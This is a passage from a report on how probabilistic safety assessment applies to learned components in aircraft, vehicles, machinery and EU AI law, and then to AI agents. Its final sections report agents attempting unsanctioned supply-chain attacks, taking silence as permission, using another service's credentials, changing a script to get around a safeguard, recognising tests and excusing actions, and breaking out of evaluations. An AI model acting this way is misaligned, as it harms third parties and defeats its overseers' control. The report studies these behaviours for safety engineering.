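- how the test results feed into the safety assessment;
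- whether the person's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong;
- how they will notice falling performance or changes in the data after deployment.

EASA attaches no error rate to these questions, but answering the fourth requires one because the safety assessment has its own numerical limits. Suppose a system uses a learned component ten times per flight hour, and any wrong answer causes a Major failure condition. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour then allows one wrong answer in a million uses. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million independent uses without an error.

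The regulator also wants the effort to match how much people rely on the system. An AI tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. For example, the yard's developer could use a second network to label training pictures. That network would need little scrutiny if staff checked every label, but if they checked only one in a hundred, a consistent labelling error could pass into the detector.

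In the United States, the FAA's limits for failure conditions apply to the whole system whatever causes the failure, so they are not relaxed for learned components. The agency hosted the August 2025 meeting at which SAE International and EUROCAE presented their draft standard. If US applicants come to rely on it, level C will be the practical ceiling for them too.

### Road vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route. It also covers automated valet parking, for which the European Commission amended the rules in 2026. The manufacturer has to choose an acceptance criterion for the whole driving system. The suggested criterion, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another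 measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

The suggested figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is stricter than the average for human driving in the United States, which is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at 25 miles per hour). Demonstrating 10⁻⁷ directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would need seven and a half years, which is far too long for a test meant to be done before the vehicles go on sale.

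The engineer can instead work back from the vehicle to the detector, as in the calculation of a validation target. In the busier yard, the scanner fails in one of 100 misses, one collision in ten is catastrophic, and a person enters the vehicle's path 0.2 times an hour. If every catastrophic mishap counts as a death:

Acceptable miss probability = 10⁻⁷ ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.0005

The detector may therefore miss at most one person in 2,000. If rain makes the scanner fail in one of every ten cases where the detector misses someone, the limit tightens to one in 20,000. The claimed rate of one in 10,000 meets the first limit but not the second. The regulation does not require a probability for the detector, but a manufacturer that adopts the suggested figure can hardly justify its design without such a probability.

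The European Commission also specifies situations in which the vehicle has to avoid a collision. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. For people and vehicles that move into its lane, there is a limit based on the time left before a collision:

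Time to collision = v ÷ 2b + r + t ÷ 2

Here v is the closing speed and b is the maximum braking, normally 6 metres per second squared. The vehicle gets r = 0.1 seconds to start braking and t = 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the time left before impact exceeds the limit, the vehicle must avoid the collision, provided the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. At 30 km/h the limit is 0.94 seconds, or about 7.9 metres. The yard vehicle needs at least 8.5 metres because its scanner, monitor and brakes take longer to respond, so it would fail this requirement by a little over half a metre.

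Testing against these limits measures the vehicle's reactions much better than its error rate. If an approval authority runs 20 crossings with a dummy, a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 has an 82% chance of detecting the dummy every time. The regulation partly compensates by also requiring an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, checks on the credibility of its simulations, and reports from vehicles in service. The manufacturer must document the uncertainty of its results and remains responsible for the vehicle's safety after approval.

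In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle forum approved requirements for automated driving, with support from the European Union, China, Japan, Britain and the United States. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

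Reports disagree about when the rules take effect, and the existence of two legal texts adds to the confusion. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expected January 2027. The formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) supports the later date. Draft Regulation 185 becomes law after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object, so it could not be in force in December 2026.

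The second text is a *global technical regulation* under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country must decide whether to adopt it into law. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not do so. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards have to be specific and objective, whereas much of the UN text describes good driving in general terms.

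The draft requires, as quoted by Sidley, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which no finite test could prove. It sets no numerical performance limits, and its main requirement is a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. According to session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

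A manufacturer could use the yard's closure statement in such a safety case almost unchanged. The monitoring requirement would also have been useful in the school-bus case, where NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, because the UN rules require the manufacturer to investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities.

Two authorities could interpret "unreasonable risk" differently. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one within the declared operating conditions. This would bring likelihood and severity back into a text that has no numbers for either. UN experts were still revising the guidance in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

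The next dispute may be over software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Dutch paper for a UN session in October 2026 favours a general system for managing AI over special test procedures. Manufacturers would not need a new approval each time they updated a model, which would save a great deal of work when updates are frequent. But retraining can make a vehicle more dangerous overall, as it did in the yard, and without a new approval, only the manufacturer's own tests could catch such a change.

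Car makers also have a voluntary specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024 to supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers data, testing, monitoring and the safety argument for the learned component, and leaves developers to justify their own performance targets.

### Industrial systems

In factories, the need for a probability depends on what the learned component does. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI:

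| Use of AI | Example in the yard | Is a failure probability needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a safety function | The detector is what stops the vehicle for people | Yes, because IEC 61508 limits how often the whole function may fail |
| Controlling equipment that a conventional safety function protects | The detector drives, and the scanner stops the vehicle | For the scanner, and for the detector only if the engineer takes credit for it |
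| Helping to design a safety function | A network suggests where to mount the scanner | Not for the network, if engineers verify the design |

The last column follows from how IEC 61508 works, since TR 5469 sets no requirements. The second arrangement lets the developer certify a conventional scanner by established methods. But if the engineer takes no credit for the detector, the scanner has to deal with all 200 people who enter the vehicle's path in a year. At 4,000 operating hours a year, keeping collisions to one in 5,000 years would allow about one dangerous scanner failure in 20 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That requires SIL 3, whereas the earlier calculation required only SIL 2 because it relied on the detector to find most people.

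An engineer who wants to use the cheaper scanner therefore has to justify the detector's miss rate. A certifier could then reasonably treat the detector as part of the protection and ask for the evidence required for a safety function.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will succeed TR 5469 and, unlike that technical report, can contain requirements because it is a technical specification. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a comprehensive guide for developers of safety-related systems that use AI, with details on machine learning and some general advice on security threats. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

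In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive funded a method for finding hazards (Chambers, 2025) that can help employers reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. Employers don't have to use it, and an inspector would still judge an employer by the general legal duty, which is the same for learned and conventional detectors.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it classifies individual systems without estimating either. An AI safety component of a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Certain other uses, such as recruitment, are high-risk because the Act lists them. As with medical software under IEC 62304, a developer can't avoid the stricter class by showing that failures are rare.

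The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, inform users, and make human oversight possible. The system must also have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

The Act comes closer than the other schemes to requiring a probability for the learned component itself. The provider must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance and suited to the intended purpose. But the provider chooses the threshold, so a yard developer could set it at one miss in 100 and meet it easily. An assessor should therefore ask how the threshold follows from the risk that remains with the scanner in place.

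The Act's high-risk requirements apply indirectly to aircraft and road vehicles, through the laws for their own sectors. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal to bring these requirements into aviation rules, and aims to maintain aviation's current level of safety. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so developers who have followed that guidance should recognise much of what the rules will require.

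The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in phases. The European Union has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A developer who starts a three-year project at the end of 2026 will finish after both dates, so would benefit from recording the data, test thresholds and model versions from the beginning.

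### The position in late 2026

| Field | Is a probability required for the learned component? | Main evidence | In force or published | Draft, proposed or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | No, but the programme needs one for each mishap | Analysis and tests set by the criticality index, then formal risk acceptance | MIL-STD-882E, with changes from 2023 | MIL-STD-882F, and the Army's revision of AMCOM Regulation 385-17 |
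| Civil aviation | No general figure, but limits apply to the failures it can cause | Data, training process, measured performance, robustness and monitoring | General safety rules, and EASA's Issue 02 as guidance | NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03; ARP6983 / ED-324, planned for publication in 2026 |
| Road vehicles, European Union | No, though 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is suggested for the whole driving system | Safety audit, set scenarios, simulation and reports from service | Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | Further duties under the AI Act, through vehicle law |
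| Road vehicles, United Nations | No | Safety management, safety case, tests and monitoring | Global technical regulation approved in June 2026, for countries to put into national law | Regulation 185, which can't take effect before the end of January 2027 |
| Industrial systems | Yes, if it is part of a safety function | Reliability of the safety function, and methods suited to its integrity level | IEC 61508, and TR 5469 as information | TS 22440 |
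| High-risk AI in the European Union | The provider sets and tests its own thresholds | Risk management, data, records, human oversight and accuracy | AI Act, since August 2024 | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |

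## Does the method work for general-purpose models and agents?

The rules for aircraft, vehicles and machinery are written for systems with a stated task and operating environment. A *general-purpose model*, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single task, and people use the same model to write code, summarise contracts and ask about their health. An *agent* is a program that uses such a model to choose its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or a command line.

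### No fixed list of actions

Suppose the yard office asks an agent to clear a backlog of late trailers and gives it four tools. A functional hazard analysis of the yard vehicle could start from a short list of functions, such as braking for a person in the path, but the agent has no such list. In 20 steps, it could use its tools in 4²⁰ (about a trillion) different sequences, not counting the different things it could write in an email.

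An analyst can still list the tools and ask what the worst use of each would be:

| Tool | Possible harmful action | Result | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read bookings | Reports the wrong trailer as late | Another trailer waits | Negligible |
| Change bookings | Cancels a refrigerated delivery | $200,000 of food spoils | Marginal |
| Send emails | Tells a contractor that a busy lane is closed to vehicles | A vehicle kills the contractor | Catastrophic |
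| Instruct vehicles | Sends a vehicle down a lane where people are working | A vehicle kills a worker | Catastrophic |

The same mistake about which lane is closed may be harmless through one tool and deadly through another. Only the yard knows which tools it has connected, so the company that sells the model can't assign a severity category for the yard. The list of tools is also less informative if one of them is a command line, because an agent can use it to write new tools.

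*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that fault trees can be insufficient because an AI system may fail in ways the diagram doesn't include. It compares the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. The comparison is too strong for a model whose weights stay fixed between updates, but an agent's behaviour does change with what it reads during a task.

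Probability suits language models better than it suits the person detector in one respect. The detector normally gives the same answer to the same picture, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent may act differently when the same situation recurs. An engineer can run one situation many times and count how often each action occurs.

### New severity categories

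MIL-STD-882E measures severity by injury, environmental damage and money, which leaves no obvious place for text that radicalises a reader. Khlaaf describes an earlier paper, *A hazard analysis framework for code synthesis large language models* (2022), in which she and four colleagues adapted the standard to models that write code. They kept its general approach but defined new harms, losses and severity categories. Her own proposal of 2023 builds on those categories:

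| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or significant loss of a system or assets |
| Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; a consequential error affecting many people |
| Major | Injury, or a consequential error affecting a few people |
| Minor | Injury or consequential error with no long-term harm |

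The categories cover more kinds of harm than the military ones, but they no longer have dollar limits, and "many" is not defined as a number. How many people an error affects also depends on how often the model makes it. If a model answers 100 million questions a week and gets one in a million badly wrong, 100 people a week receive a bad answer. An assessor who rates the error's severity as Critical because it affects many people, and its likelihood as Frequent because it happens every week, has counted the same people twice.

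Because general-purpose models lack an operational design domain, Khlaaf proposes writing one for each application. The assessor describes the field of use, the people involved, the part of the system where the hazard arises, any protected groups and the assets at stake. In one example, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data poorly represent some groups. In her template, Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning Critical severity and Probable likelihood.

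The likelihood rating of B is not based on any measurement. Khlaaf considers estimating likelihood beyond the scope of her paper, and her hazard entries are illustrations. Her template also keeps the likelihood rating, which is the weakest part of the military method for software, but has no field for the software control category, which was designed to replace it.

### Likelihood without failure records

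Wisakanto and colleagues try to estimate the likelihood of harm by adapting *probabilistic risk assessment*, which nuclear engineers use to calculate how often a sequence of events would damage a reactor core. Assessors start with what an AI system can do and what it can access, then trace how this could harm society. They place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

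Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty better than precise guesses, but the uncertainty grows along a chain of events. If a harm requires four steps and each probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of 10,000. The likely range is less than 200-fold if the errors in the four estimates are independent, because they partly cancel, but errors from a blind spot the assessors share wouldn't cancel in this way.

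*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends estimating the likelihood and amount of harm for each step of a scenario. Where there are no data, trained experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of combinations of values from those ranges to show how widely the result could vary. The steps may also depend on each other. In the paper's example, someone sending fraudulent emails learns from the first 100 failures before attempt 101, so a model that treats all the attempts alike would underestimate the risk.

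The paper also compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. In all five, organisations combine probabilities with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Aviation, for example, requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Developers can't yet offer such a guarantee for the behaviour of a general-purpose model, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI with provable properties. But some guarantees can come from outside the model. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, regardless of its training.

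| Proposal | Likelihood | Severity | Tried on a real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 framework for code-writing models | Probability of the hazard, as in MIL-STD-882E | New categories for harms from language models | Aimed at real products, but Khlaaf reports no measured likelihoods from it |
| Khlaaf | Five frequency levels, with no method for choosing one | The same categories, applied to each use | No, illustrative hazards only |
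| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands, such as powers of ten | Bands of harm to society | Released as a workbook for assessors |
| Touzet and colleagues | A probability for each step of a scenario | An amount of harm | No, a review and a proposed framework |

Most published figures for general-purpose models measure what a model can do when asked, rather than the likelihood or severity of harm. Touzet and colleagues argue that such scores can inform a risk estimate but can't replace it. A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, produced results of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over part of a simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

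The models were told to break in. The network had no security staff to respond, some of its usual protections were off, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. To estimate the risk to such an organisation, an assessor would also need to know how often attackers try and how often defenders stop them. Cost affects how often attackers try. The typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with its successor, so the same budget would now pay for about two and a half times as many successful runs.

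### A rate of 29.2%

AISI has also measured how often an agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested, which is much closer to what a safety engineer needs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested the model before its public release. A *supply-chain attack* tampers with software that other people rely on.

The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. In most of them, the agent was partway through a difficult cybersecurity exercise and its earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the networks it could target. The internet wasn't among them, but the agent appeared to have access to it. Other language models simulated the results of the agent's actions, so it couldn't affect any real system. The researchers ran each scenario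 five times, with OpenAI's protective classifiers switched off.

The most severe action was an attempt to put malicious code into outside software that the agent had no permission to touch. GPT-6 Astra attempted this in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which is older than both and faced fewer scenarios, never attempted it.

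Like the detector's miss rate for crouching workers, the 29.2% is the probability of a wrong action in a particular kind of situation, and an engineer still has to multiply it by how often that situation occurs. If a company gave the agent a million tasks a year and one in 1,000 resembled the test, it could expect 292 such attempts a year. If only one in a million did, it could expect one about every three and a half years. AISI's test doesn't show which frequency is closer to the truth, and its scenarios were designed to be unusually provocative.

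The figure is also not a probability of harm, because it includes attempts that the simulated owners of the software rejected, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked many of the others. However, some runs reached their time limit before the agent had finished, so longer runs might have produced a higher rate.

The sampling error is also too large to justify reporting a decimal place. If the 450 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 33%. But they aren't independent, because each of the 90 scenarios was run five times. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 90 independent observations, and the interval would be about 20% to 39%.

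Small changes to the situation mattered more than any of this. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in early testing, Astra made the attempt in 26 of 50 runs. The researchers then added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. An operational profile for an agent therefore has to describe how people word their instructions.

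The assessment also has to describe who answers the agent's questions. In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. The reply was always an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A person who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never asked, so a person would have had no chance to refuse.

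OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. In a simulation based on internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra used a service's login details to read workplace messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

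Both results can be right, because the tests cover different situations. If Sol attempted as many tasks as Astra, Astra took a harmful action in about one ordinary task in 1,600 and Sol in about one in 740. In AISI's scenarios, the rates were 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. If all the harmful actions are equally bad, Astra is safer when fewer than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's scenarios, and Sol is safer when more do. The harms aren't equally bad, so the real break-even point could be quite different, but a company still needs to know something about its own mix of tasks to choose between the models on safety.

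### When a model recognises the test

These rates are useful only if the test doesn't change the behaviour. A detector in a freight yard meets this condition because it has no information about why it receives a picture. But an agent can read file names, dates and error messages, any of which may reveal that its environment is artificial. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

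The effect on the estimate is easy to write down. Let r be the share of runs in which the model treats its surroundings as a test, a the rate of harmful actions in those runs, and b the rate in the others:

Measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the model takes real use to be real, b is the rate that matters. With a measured rate of 29.2%, and invented values for r, it could lie anywhere in these ranges:

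| Share of runs treated as a test | Lowest possible b | Highest possible b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 20% | 11.5% | 36.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 58.4% |

More runs wouldn't narrow the ranges. The error could go in either direction, because a model might behave well if the situation looks like a test, or carelessly if it looks like nobody can get hurt.

The problem is worse for a model that has not failed in testing. Showing that its failure probability is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the model recognised 99% of those runs as tests and always behaved well in them, only the other 300 would count, which is enough to show a failure probability below about one in 100.

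Souly and colleagues found that Astra often considered whether parts of its environment were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. It did so more often than the two older models. The researchers think this may explain part of the increase in harmful actions, though they can't say how much. Even r is hard to measure, because their tools sometimes missed such remarks when searching whole transcripts. They made the simulation more realistic after early tests and began checking each message separately.

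They still consider the behaviour dangerous. Astra often went ahead while uncertain whether its targets were real, and in some runs it attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. Some of its reasons for thinking the targets were simulated were false. For instance, it claimed that a 64-character code was one character short and therefore fake. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated may have been an excuse for its actions rather than their cause. An agent that can mistake a real target for a simulated one may also do so in real use, in which case a matters as well as b.

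An accident provides the best evidence against dismissing the results. In July 2026, AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the live internet. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The incident shows that such actions aren't confined to simulations, but 10 in 122 is no better as a general rate because it comes from one task. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the classifiers. AISI urged "caution and nuance" in interpreting the incident, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

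Counting events in ordinary use, as Waymo does over the miles its driverless cars travel, avoids the artificial setting. OpenAI says it is broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which could provide such counts. But counting works best for frequent, minor events. The first Catastrophic action counted could be the accident that the assessment was meant to prevent.

### Bounded use and false assurance

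Khlaaf makes the best case for keeping the method. She argues, by analogy with aircraft certification, that it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task before assessing it for a single one.

Limiting an agent to a narrow use can help a lot. If the yard lets its agent only read and change bookings, the worst result in the table is Marginal. The yard could have the agent propose changes for a few months while staff continue to make them. After about 3,000 typical proposals without a costly error, the yard could be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one in 1,000 proposals. Because the agent would be doing real work in its usual setting, there would be much less concern about it recognizing a test. The yard would need to start the count again if it changed the model version or the instructions.

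Touzet and colleagues give further reasons to use numbers. Estimates for separate steps show where a safety measure would help most, and an assessor can check them against later incidents and correct them. A range also conveys uncertainty better than a word such as "Remote".

The objection is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures, especially precise ones. Khlaaf supports MIL-STD-882E but considers it infeasible to measure software safety as if failures were random. She also fears that using safety terms without the usual rigour will give a false sense of assurance. Her first point goes too far for the bookings agent, because the yard can count its errors. It is much more persuasive for an agent with wide access and a very rare, very severe failure, because nearly all of the estimate would be judgement.

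Bounded use also depends on the boundary holding. Help Net Security reports that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, began when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation. Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI recommends confinement and monitoring but warns that both could become less reliable as models improve.

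The yard should therefore treat the restrictions on its agent as barriers that can fail, and test them. If the bookings system shares a network with the vehicle controls, a Marginal rating is justified only while the separation between them holds. Running the agent on a network with no route to the vehicles would be safer than instructing it to leave them alone. A wrong booking could still send a driver on foot into a busy lane, so the analyst would also have to check what people do with the agent's output.
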